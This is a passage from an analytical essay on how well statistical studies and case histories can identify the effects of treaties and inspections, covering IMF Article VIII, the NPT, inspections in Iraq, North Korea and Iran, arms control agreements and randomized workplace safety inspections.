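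This fault may also explain the negative ρ. When the predicted chance is that close to certainty, hidden factors have nothing left to explain and the correction falls to zero. If the 1,232 are all years after signature, only about 56 of the model's 1,288 signatory observations provide any information about ρ, and most of those must be years in which a state signed. The Fund expects a clean record in those years, so ρ may reflect the Fund's entry condition instead of lasting good intentions.

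Simmons and Hopkins then changed the modelling choices one at a time to see which had reduced the original estimate. The table shows the results for a state one year past its last restriction.

| Model | Reduction in the chance of restricting payments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons's 2000 model (logit), re-estimated | 26 points | 20 to 32 |
| The same model with a probit curve | 22 points | 17 to 27 |
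| Simmons's model with two yes-or-no indicators for time since the last restriction | 12.4 points | 8 to 17 |
| Separate equations for signatories and non-signatories, without selection | 16.4 points | 2.6 to 30.8 |
| Separate equations with selection, as in von Stein's model | 12.9 points | −3.5 to 28.5 |

Logit and probit are two standard curves for turning a propensity into a probability. Switching from one to the other lowers the estimate by 4 points, and changing the treatment of time lowers it by much more. States that have recently restricted payments tend to do so again, so every model has to allow for the time since the last restriction. Simmons had used smooth curves for this, while von Stein used indicators. With everything else held fixed, allowing for selection lowers the estimate by only 3.5 points. For states that restricted payments in the previous year, it lowers the estimate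 from 13.7 points to 9.8.

These results undermine von Stein's claim that selection explains most of the original estimate, but they do not restore that estimate. The effect is not well established, because it roughly halves when one treatment of time replaces another, and Simmons and Hopkins accept that both treatments are reasonable. They stress that the smaller effect still matters. A state one year past its last restriction has a 24% chance of returning to restrictions if it has not signed and an 11% chance if it has.

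The estimate also depends on which states are considered. Von Stein estimated the effect that signing would have on the average non-signatory. In Simmons and Hopkins's replication, that effect is 10 points and the effect on the average signatory is 14, although the intervals around the two figures overlap. The order was the reverse in the invented population at the start, where non-joiners had more to gain from the regime than joiners.

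### Matching signatories with similar states

Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that looked the same beforehand and compares their later behavior. Matching requires no assumption about the distribution of hidden factors, but it does assume that the paired states have no unmeasured differences.

The study divided the data into six-year windows. In 66 of these, a state signed in the fifth year, so the window covered the four years before signature, the year of signature and the year after. Another 1,634 windows were available for comparison. For each window, the study estimated a propensity score, the chance that a state with those measured characteristics would sign. The score averaged 43% for signatories and 2% for the comparison windows, so most non-signatories were too different to be useful. The study then paired signatories' windows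 with comparison windows that had the same number of years of restrictions over the first four years and similar propensity scores.

They also tried to measure the hidden factor that worried von Stein. A government determined to open its economy should show this in its other policies, so they recorded whether it allowed capital to move freely, whether it belonged to the world trade regime and how democratic it was. Free movement of capital strongly predicted signature, but the other two did not clearly do so. After matching, signatories and non-signatories were alike on nearly all these measures.

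Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by an estimated 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature (95% interval −0.7 to 35.6) and by 24.2 points in the following year (3.9 to 43.1). These estimates are close to Simmons's original figure but much less precise.

The matched sets also leave out many signatories, because only 42 to 47 of the 66 had a close enough match, depending on how Simmons and Hopkins filled in missing data. In one matched set, signatories restricted payments 70.5% of the time at the start of the window and 65.9% of the time in the year before signing. Among all signatories, the share had fallen to 31% by then. Matching evidently removed many of the early-reforming states that the dispute was about.

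The remaining late reformers can also bias the comparison. A government might take office in the fifth year, decide to open the economy, lift its restrictions and sign Article VIII within a few months. Its record over the previous four years would look the same as that of a country where no such decision was coming, so matching would attribute the whole change to the treaty. This possibility is realistic, since Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, found that partisan shifts in a country's executive, to the left or the right, affect whether the country keeps its commitments on opening capital markets. They noted that earlier statistical models of treaty compliance had left out such shifts.

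The estimates therefore range from about 10 to 24 points, and neither side can show that its own is free of selection effects. An event that led some states but not others to sign, without changing how much they wanted open markets, would help settle this, but neither side found one. Even with such an event, how to count early reform would depend on whether the reformers would have acted if Article VIII had never existed. The data can't be used to test this because Article VIII existed for every state in them.

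Even if researchers agreed on an estimate of Article VIII's effect, it would reflect commitment rather than monitoring, because the IMF also consults with members that have not signed, and the matched groups had almost identical exposure to IMF surveillance.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, the first part of an essay by Bressler for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The claim leaves out states that never joined and any state that withdrew before building a weapon, as North Korea did. It also covers only finished weapons, so a member that began a weapons programme and abandoned it counts as a success for the treaty.

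The most careful statistical test is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), in which Fuhrmann and Lupu studied the years from 1970 to 2000. They wanted to compare states that had been equally willing to commit themselves. Willingness cannot be observed, so they estimated each state's probability of ratifying the NPT. They then paired country-years (one country in one year) that were similar in this probability and other measured characteristics, but in which one country had joined the treaty and the other had not.

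In the second part of the essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Bressler reports that the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% for NPT members and 6.65% for non-members, nearly six times as high.

If every year were an independent draw at these rates, the chance of pursuing weapons at least once in 30 years would be 1 − 0.9886³⁰, or about 29%, for members and 1 − 0.9335³⁰, or about 87%, for non-members. The annual rates come from a matched sample, which leaves out members that resemble no non-member, so they don't show that most of the world's countries would have sought the bomb without the treaty. A small, secure country that always meant to join has no counterpart outside the treaty, and many members are probably like this. If the non-member rate of 6.65% applied to 190 countries, about 13 would pursue weapons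 every year.

Compounding the annual rate can mislead even within the matched sample, because the years are not independent. If one of fifteen non-members runs a weapons programme for all 30 years and the others never start one, 6.7% of these countries are pursuing weapons in any given year, almost exactly the estimated rate. Compounding that rate over 30 years implies that 87% of them would pursue weapons at some point, but only one of the fifteen, or 7%, does.

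Earlier studies disagreed on whether the treaty has any effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 quantitative studies, of which 6 found that members were less likely to proliferate and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. The 13 studies are not independent tests, because they all draw on the small number of nuclear weapons programmes that have existed. Governments keep these programmes secret, so researchers disagree about which states had one and when it began and ended. Bressler warns that recoding a few events can change a study's conclusion.

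### How much hidden selection would explain the gap

Matching cannot remove differences in intentions that governments hide, but we can calculate how strongly those intentions would have to be associated with membership to explain the gap. Suppose the treaty had no effect, and that some governments secretly wanted weapons. Each of these had a 20% chance of pursuing them in a given year, and no other government ever did. To reproduce the estimated rates, 33% of the matched non-members would have to secretly want weapons, compared with just under 6% of the matched members. If the two groups were equal in size, the odds of being a member would be about one eighth as high for a government that secretly wanted weapons as for one that didn't. Even if every government that wanted weapons pursued them every year, the odds would still have to differ by a factor of six.

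Fuhrmann and Lupu's own sensitivity analysis uses a similar measure from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. His Γ is the factor by which a hidden trait would have to change the odds of membership within a matched pair to account for the result. When Γ is 1, either state in a pair is equally likely to be the member. When Γ is 2, the chance for one of them could be anywhere between one third and two thirds. Bressler reports in his CSIS essay that the hidden bias would have to be quite large to reverse the finding.

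Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, recommend judging whether a hidden factor is large by comparing it with factors that researchers have measured. If a small rise in national income doubles the odds that a country signs some treaty, a hidden trait could plausibly double them too. The wish for a nuclear weapon probably affects the decision to join a treaty banning nuclear weapons more than most recorded characteristics do, so a sixfold or eightfold difference in the odds of joining is conceivable. But some governments that want weapons also have reasons to join, because membership brings access to nuclear technology and lowers suspicion. If many of them joined, hidden selection would be weaker, or would even make the treaty look less effective than it was.

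Chaudoin and colleagues turn their advice into a ratio, based on a method by the economists Altonji, Elder and Taber:

sensitivity ratio = estimated effect ÷ bias that would arise if hidden factors sorted members from non-members as strongly as measured factors do

A ratio of 3 means hidden selection would have to be three times as strong as measured selection to explain the whole result, while a ratio below 1 means it could be weaker than measured selection and still do so.

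Chaudoin and colleagues applied the ratio to a published finding that membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) raises government revenue as a share of GDP by 3.69 per cent. The finding was highly significant and held up after matching. They think it is probably spurious, because the WTO limits tariffs, which are a source of revenue, and because well-governed countries are both more likely to join and better at collecting taxes. The ratio was a fairly reassuring 1.41 when calculated with every variable in the original study. But some of those variables, such as time trends, have no theoretical connection with who joins. When Chaudoin and colleagues dropped the trend, lag and dummy variables, the ratio fell to 0.98. The irrelevant variables had made the result look more robust because they added to the total variation without separating members from non-members.

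### How often such comparisons find effects that aren't there

Chaudoin and colleagues also tested how often comparisons of members and non-members find spurious effects. They took 94 statistical specifications from 16 published studies, with outcomes that mostly had little or no theoretical connection to the WTO, and added WTO membership as a possible cause. Membership appeared to have a statistically significant effect on 34% of the outcomes, while chance alone should produce about 5% at the usual threshold.

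They repeated the exercise with a treaty on trade in endangered species, which should have even less influence on a country's economy or politics, and found similarly high rates of false positives. Even after standard adjustments for countries, years and trends, between 25% and 42% of the outcomes still showed a significant effect, depending on the combination of adjustments.

A false positive rate this high makes a significant result much weaker evidence of a real effect. Suppose half of the treaty effects researchers look for are real and studies detect 80% of the real ones. If 5% of the tests with no real effect came out significant, 94% of significant findings would be true. If 34% did, only 70% would be true. The rate for the NPT may differ, because these outcomes come from other fields and Fuhrmann and Lupu took more care over selection than most. Still, their finding needs support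 beyond its statistical significance.

### Three kinds of member

Bressler doubts that more sophisticated statistics would be enough. In the CSIS essay, he describes governments that never wanted nuclear weapons and joined because they gave up nothing by doing so. Others planned to seek weapons but joined reluctantly because allies pressed them, they hoped to get nuclear technology, or they feared becoming outcasts. Safeguards and the threat of sanctions then hindered them. In other countries, leaders joined sincerely but were succeeded by leaders who wanted weapons and could not expel the inspectors without revealing their plans.

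The treaty has no effect on weapons in the first case but may have a large effect in the other two. All three kinds of government appear in the data as members without a bomb, and all have an incentive to claim that they never wanted one. Bressler therefore suspects that the available data cannot isolate the treaty's effect, which would make it one of what the economists Angrist and Pischke call "fundamentally unidentified questions". He still regards Fuhrmann and Lupu's study as the most credible statistical answer so far, and as strong evidence for a large effect if hidden bias is limited.

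Bressler shows that a list of members, dates and weapons programmes cannot separate the three kinds of government. He allows that they might still be separated using an instrumental variable, if someone finds one, or historical documents that reveal what governments wanted before they joined.

### When one member's behaviour depends on another's

Matching also assumes that each country's behaviour depends on its own membership and not on what other members do. Kaplow gives a reason to doubt this in *Research*, an overview of his published work. Using data on nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010, he found that members were more likely to pursue weapons when there had been more violations of the regime in recent years. He argues that each state is willing to comply only as long as others do, and judges their compliance by the regime's record.

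If he is right, inspections that deter one violation also make others less likely, and comparing members with non-members misses this benefit when it reaches both groups. His result is open to question, because a shared cause, such as a worsening security situation, could produce a cluster of violations without any country reacting to another. It is still a reason not to treat the 5.5-point gap between members and non-members as the treaty's total effect.

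An estimate for 1970–2000 may also be a poor guide to what the treaty does now. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow built statistical models on data from one period and tested how well they predicted proliferation in others. He found that the factors associated with seeking weapons have shifted over time. Nuclear technology has also become easier to obtain. Estimating the treaty's effect in recent years would be difficult because few non-members remain for comparison.

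### Separating inspection from the rest of the treaty

Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is unbiased, it measures the combined effect of everything that comes with joining the NPT. A state that joins makes a public promise, accepts IAEA inspection, gains access to civil nuclear technology and exposes itself to sanctions if it breaks that promise. Inspection could account for most of the 5.5 points or almost none of them.

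Inspection may even have a larger effect than the whole package, because parts of the package may work against each other. Kaplow and Robert Brown studied the technical assistance that the IAEA has provided since 1972 as part of the bargain with its members. They found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. Countries that already wanted weapons may have asked for that kind of help. But if the assistance did encourage proliferation, the other parts of the treaty must have done more good than the treaty's net effect suggests.

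Some non-members also accept IAEA inspection of particular facilities, so the comparison is not strictly between inspected and uninspected states. Comparing states with and without the additional protocol is cleaner, because many states have adopted it and the promise not to build weapons is the same either way. Fuhrmann and Lupu's data are of little use for estimating the protocol's effect, because the IAEA approved the model text only in 1997 and their data end in 2000.

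A researcher could follow treaty members before and after they adopted the treaty's verification protocol and compare them with members that had not yet adopted it. All of these states would have made the same treaty commitment, but selection would still affect the comparison because adopting the protocol is voluntary. Governments with nothing to hide can adopt it at little risk, which would make the protocol look effective. Other governments adopt it because their neighbours suspect them, which would make it look ineffective. Recorded violations could also rise after adoption because inspectors see more.

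The rarity of weapons programmes may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Suppose a study follows 100 states with the protocol and 50 without it for ten years. Suppose also that the annual chance of pursuing weapons is 1.14% without the protocol, which is probably too high for members as a whole, and that the protocol halves it. Each group would then have about six programmes on average. With so few events, the 95% interval for the protocol's estimated effect would run from a reduction of more than 80% to an increase of about 60%. Even with random assignment and perfect detection, a study of this size would probably fail to show that the protocol had any effect.

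## Case histories of arms inspections

Weapons programmes are too rare for statistics to isolate the effect of inspectors, but historians can study closely why a particular government acted as it did. If minutes or recordings show that ministers dropped a plan because they expected inspectors to find it, they are evidence of what the government would have done without inspections, which counts of members and violations cannot provide.

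Historians mostly write about the famous failures of arms inspections. Suppose 30 governments would cheat if nobody inspected them, and inspections deter 25 of them. If historians study only the five that cheat anyway, inspections will seem to fail every time. The 25 deterred governments never start a weapons programme, so from outside they look like governments that never wanted one.

Many lesser-known cases exist. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, counts more than 20 states that have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1970, of which only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter 2010) notes that most countries with civil nuclear programmes seriously considered a military one at some point, and that the overwhelming majority of these gave up long before they had a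 weapon. The four countries below are all famous cases, which can show how an inspection record misleads but not how often inspections succeed.

### South Africa: inspectors arrive after disarmament

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs. F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled after he became president in 1989, and the country joined the NPT in July 1991. Potter lists four states that eliminated a nuclear arsenal and joined the treaty. Only South Africa had built its own weapons, while the other three inherited theirs from the Soviet Union.

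IAEA inspectors arrived in South Africa later in 1991. They saw a stock of highly enriched uranium, a shut-down enrichment plant and the plant's operating records, and found no sign that the country's declaration was incomplete. They did not learn that the uranium had come from bombs until March 1993, when de Klerk told parliament. An observer in 1992 could reasonably have inferred that South Africa had no bombs, but not that inspectors had removed them. Even the good record before 1991 was misleading, because the agency was inspecting a research reactor and a power station while the government enriched uranium for bombs at a plant inspectors could not enter.

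The prospect of inspection may still have influenced South Africa's decision to dismantle its nuclear weapons. De Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty meant admitting inspectors, which was a reason to dismantle every bomb. But the decision may also have been a response to the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola, the end of the Cold War, and the government's preparations to give up white rule. Officials destroyed many of the programme's papers, so historians rely heavily on what the participants said afterwards.

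### Iraq: a good record while arming, a bad one after disarming

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha, counted the reactor fuel and correctly found that none was missing. But Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium in buildings the inspectors did not visit, some of them at the same site. An observer should have inferred from the inspections only that Iraq had not diverted the declared fuel. Intelligence agencies did little better. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq also hid the extent of the programme from the United States.

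The inspections may nevertheless have slowed Iraq down. The quickest way to build a single bomb was to use the highly enriched fuel that inspectors were counting, and Iraq began a crash effort to do so only after invading Kuwait in August 1990, when it had much less to lose by being caught. If the inspections kept Iraq from using that fuel until then, they also pushed the work on a bomb into hidden buildings.

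After the war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. According to an account in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, Saddam Hussein promised to hand over the weapons but tried to hide some, and had the rest destroyed in secret once inspectors caught his government lying. He kept no records of the destruction. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* explains that this made it impossible for inspectors to establish exactly what Iraq had once possessed. When Iraq revealed more about its past programmes in 1995, inspectors and American leaders became more convinced that it was still hiding something.

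Iraq gained little by being honest. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a leadership that expected sanctions to continue whether it revealed more or denied everything. The leadership also had trouble controlling its officials. A Belfer Center notice for a seminar by the same scholar, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, says that officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

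Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the obstructed visits involved Saddam's palaces or the office in charge of his personal security. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Their fear was realistic because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping groups that wanted to overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

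How strongly the obstruction suggested that Iraq had banned weapons depends on how likely a disarmed Iraq was to obstruct inspectors too. Suppose an analyst in 2002 starts with a 50% chance that Iraq has banned weapons, and thinks an armed Iraq would obstruct visits to the palaces 90% of the time. If she thinks a disarmed Iraq would do so only 10% of the time, obstruction raises her estimate to 90%. If she recognises that Saddam would guard his palaces in any case, and thinks a disarmed Iraq would obstruct visits 80% of the time, her estimate rises only to 53%.

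Inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the March 2003 invasion, but found no stockpiles. If those inspections had a 60% chance of finding any stockpiles that existed, the second estimate should have fallen from 53% to 31%, while the first would still have been 78%. The two estimates differ because of an untested assumption about a disarmed Iraq. Coe and Vaynman note that the American intelligence agencies' conclusion in 2002 rested almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq had hidden things so well before.

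### North Korea: caught, and then gone

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the IAEA begin full inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the agency's chemical analysis of samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to visit two undeclared waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. An observer should have inferred that the declaration was false, but could not have determined from the samples how much plutonium was undeclared.

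North Korea suspended its withdrawal and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at the Yongbyon site to monitor the freeze, and plutonium production there stopped for eight years. But North Korea also secretly began working on uranium enrichment, which the inspectors at Yongbyon could not see. The deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

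North Korea resumed plutonium production within weeks of the inspectors' departure, but this timing does not by itself show that inspection had been holding it back. The United States and its partners had stopped the oil deliveries shortly before both events. A government that had frozen its plants in exchange for the oil would have restarted them at about the same time, with or without inspectors.

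### Iran: what inspectors knew, and when they stopped knowing it

Inspectors knew a great deal about Iran's declared nuclear material until June 2025. Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, recorded that in September 2020 the IAEA was still verifying that Iran had not diverted any of this material, and had just taken samples at one of two suspected undeclared sites. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% (weapons-grade is about 90%) on 13 June 2025, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* reports that, by an IAEA measure, the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

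Inspectors knew less about undeclared work. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that the IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, although Iran insists that its programme is peaceful. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed for years to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, quotes the board's complaint that Iran had been "sanitizing locations". If so, the prospect of inspection led Iran to remove evidence. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reports that the agency also said before the attacks that it had "no indication" of a systematic programme to build a weapon. The two findings are compatible, because a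 government can hide past work without having a current weapons programme.

Iran and the agency lost contact in stages, and each stage removed a different kind of knowledge.

| Date | What ended | What the IAEA has been unable to establish since |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | The additional protocol, early design information and visits to centrifuge workshops | How many centrifuges Iran has, and whether it has undeclared sites |
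| June 2025 | Visits to the seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material | How much enriched uranium Iran has, and where it is |
| February 2026 | Visits to undamaged facilities, apart from the Bushehr power station | Whether Iran has moved or used the material at those facilities |

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew its inspectors for their safety, so the war caused the first break in access, not an Iranian decision to hide something. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. After a September agreement in Cairo, it let inspectors into several undamaged sites, including Bushehr and the Tehran research reactor, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran ended that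 agreement in November, and new American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again.

Since then inspectors have visited only Bushehr, in June and in September. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) says Iran gave no access to any nuclear facility during the period the agency's September report covers. The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance that month, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

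The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, and it has now missed about 17 in a row. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board meeting on 19 November. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

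As in Iraq, an observer can infer little from Iran's refusal to admit inspectors, because even a government that had moved no uranium would keep them out if it feared their findings would guide the next air strike. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly says that the IAEA's inability to rule out diversion is not evidence of diversion.

Outsiders can still learn a few things. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judges it likely that Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% survived the June 2025 attacks. Satellite images reported by the IAEA in February 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of that uranium, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first attacks. Inspectors were due to visit it the day the attacks began, and they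 still do not know exactly where it is.

### Comparing agreements that were easy and hard to verify

The five agreements below differ in how easily each side could check on the other. Comparing them may still leave conclusions dependent on individual countries' secrets.

| Agreement | What it limited | Means of checking | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties, 1922–1936 | Large warships | Spies and newspapers | The powers largely kept to the limits on battleships until Japan left |
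| First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites | Both sides largely kept the launcher limits, but the Soviet Union built a banned radar |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001, and satellites | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, and the United States later accused Russia of a breach |
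| New START, 2011–2026 | Long-range nuclear forces, including 1,550 deployed warheads on each side | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges and satellites | Inspections stopped in 2020 and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975 | All biological weapons | No inspectorate | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |

The naval treaties worked without inspectors because a battleship takes years to build in an open dockyard. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for the number of ships and the size of their guns. Spies could not measure small excesses in tonnage, and Italy built cruisers well above the limit. The treaties reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade while other kinds of arming continued. Governments could not agree on limits for armies or air forces.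 There, an inspector would have had to tell an airliner factory from a bomber factory, and might have seen how weak British defences were.

The Allies imposed intrusive inspections on Germany after the First World War. British and French officials believed that the inspections worked, and the British worried about what would happen as the inspectors withdrew in the 1920s. Germany did rearm after they left, but a new government under Hitler ordered most of it. While the inspectors were still in Germany, the German army began training pilots in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not see it.

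Two Cold War negotiations come closer to holding the weapons constant. Talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. But by 1972 the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles, so a freeze would no longer keep it behind the United States. Satellites could detect violations, as they did in 1983 when they revealed a banned Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down.

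The INF missiles were too small and mobile to monitor by satellite alone. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own plants. The second round produced a narrower plan in which inspectors watched one missile factory with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Coe and Vaynman cite Politburo accounts in which Soviet leaders decided that their generals wanted to hide waste and incompetence more than military secrets. Those accounts help to explain why the Soviet Union admitted inspectors, but they do not show that it would have kept banned missiles without inspections.

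The United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile in the years after INF inspections ended in 2001. Inspections may have restrained Russia until then, but any such tests could also have been a response to the US withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences, or to China's buildup of medium-range missiles, which no treaty limited. Even if inspections had continued, inspectors visiting the old declared sites might well have missed a new missile.

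New START provides the best natural comparison of periods with and without inspections, because it was the pandemic, rather than any wish to cheat, that stopped inspections in March 2020. The weapons limits stayed the same. But inspections had been the best way to count the warheads on each missile, so stopping them also removed the evidence of their effect. By August 2022 the gap was no longer accidental, because Russia refused to let inspections resume, and in 2023 it suspended its participation. The US State Department then said it could not determine whether Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, although it saw no large-scale breach. SWP notes that the treaty expired without a successor, ending the series of limits that began in 1972.

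### Why the biological weapons case does not show that inspection would have worked

A supporter of inspections can point out that the INF treaty had inspectors and eliminated the missiles it covered, while the Biological Weapons Convention had none and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989 and described the weapons programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

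The difference in compliance between the two treaties reflects both inspection and the other differences between missiles and germs. A missile is a large object with no civilian use, whereas the tanks that grow anthrax also grow vaccines, and a laboratory can destroy a culture in hours. These conditions made cheating on the biological weapons convention easy, and they were part of the reason negotiators left inspectors out of it. The United States had less to lose from an unverified treaty because it had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, thinking them of little military use.

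After 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq had far more access than any treaty provides. They visited the country's main biological weapons factory, which Iraq presented as an animal feed plant, but for years could not prove what it was. They did trace imports of bacterial growth medium far beyond what Iraqi hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted to producing biological agents. It admitted to filling weapons with them only after Saddam's son-in-law defected that August. Coe and Vaynman attribute the discovery of the program to his defection, which gives the inspectors too little credit.

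Inspectors could make progress, but it took them four years in a defeated country under sanctions. The Soviet Union would not have accepted such terms in 1972. An inspectorate that it might have accepted would have had much weaker powers, and the chance of such an inspectorate finding the Soviet programme is unknown. Demanding stronger powers might have prevented any convention from being agreed.

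### What a case must show to count as evidence of effect

To credit inspections with changing behaviour, the change has to come after they begin or become likely, and preferably the behaviour changes again when they end. Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in the summer of 1991 meets the first condition. Sanctions had been in place since August 1990, and from April 1991 the Security Council had made lifting them conditional on disarmament, but Iraq went on hiding weapons and destroyed them after inspectors caught it lying. Sanctions alone do not explain why Iraq waited, although they are probably a large part of why being caught mattered.

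Iraq fits the second condition less well. Inspectors were absent from December 1998 to November 2002, and the American team that searched the country after the invasion found that Iraq had not rebuilt its stockpiles in those years, although it had worked on missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Coe and Vaynman cite the same team's finding that Iraq meant to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended. This suggests that by then sanctions were restraining Iraq more than inspectors were. Fear that the inspectors would return may also have restrained it.

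Records that officials made for each other at the time are better evidence of why a government gave up a weapon than speeches or memoirs, because such governments like to say they never wanted one. To support the claim that inspections worked, the records also need to give detection as a reason. Saddam's recordings are good evidence of why he obstructed inspectors, but not of why he disarmed. Access to records is also selective. The Iraqi recordings became available because an army captured them, while governments that inspections quietly deterred have mostly kept their files closed.

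Potter quotes a review by Lawrence Scheinman which found that in virtually every case, something other than the NPT could explain a state's decision about nuclear weapons or the treaty. Potter's own research on Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons, found that the treaty was only a secondary factor. Ukraine needed foreign capital, and the leader of Belarus was a nuclear physicist who thought the weapons were immoral. But an alternative explanation isn't right just because it is available; it also has to predict something that the inspection account does not.

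Iran between 2016 and early 2021 helps separate the effect of inspections from that of sanctions, because the president, the supreme leader and the inspections stayed the same while sanctions changed. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67% in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran exceeded the limit in July 2019 and reached 20% in January 2021, while the additional protocol was still in force and inspectors were still measuring enrichment. If inspections alone had been holding enrichment down, it should have stayed down. The loss of sanctions relief explains the change better. Inspections did let the other governments see that Iran was complying, and without that evidence they might never have agreed to lift sanctions.

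## Field experiments with inspections and audits

In the case histories, inspectors went where a government let them in or where somebody already suspected cheating. A field experiment removes this selection effect by using a lottery to choose who gets inspected.

If an agency lists 200 factories and a computer picks 100 at random for extra visits, owners who meant to obey anyway and owners who meant to cheat are equally likely to be picked. In the notation of the opening identity, E[Y₀ | picked] then equals E[Y₀ | not picked], apart from chance differences. The selection effect is zero on average, so the observed difference between the groups estimates the effect of the extra visits. This holds even for unrecorded traits, such as owners' intentions, which matching cannot be guaranteed to balance. Chance differences tend to be smaller in larger samples, and the standard error indicates how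 large they could be.

Even when inspections are assigned at random, violations are more likely to be detected in the group inspected more often, so the experimenter also needs a measure of behaviour that works equally well in both groups. In most of these experiments the comparison group can also be inspected, only less often, so the result is the effect of additional verification. If the possibility of a visit improves behaviour in both groups, the comparison misses that improvement.

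### Workplace safety in California

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident or a complaint, which makes inspected workplaces look dangerous. But California's regulator also chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. According to a U.S. Department of Labor review, the study compared how the two groups changed over time.

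Levine (2012) testified to a US House of Representatives committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or the firms' ability to stay in business.

Injuries are a useful outcome because safety rules exist to prevent them, and workers claim compensation whether or not an inspector has visited. A recently inspected employer might press workers not to file claims, which would look like an improvement in safety, but this would mostly suppress claims for minor injuries, and injury costs fell by more than the number of injuries did. Levine also told the committee that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. That total depends on the effect holding far beyond these 409 workplaces.

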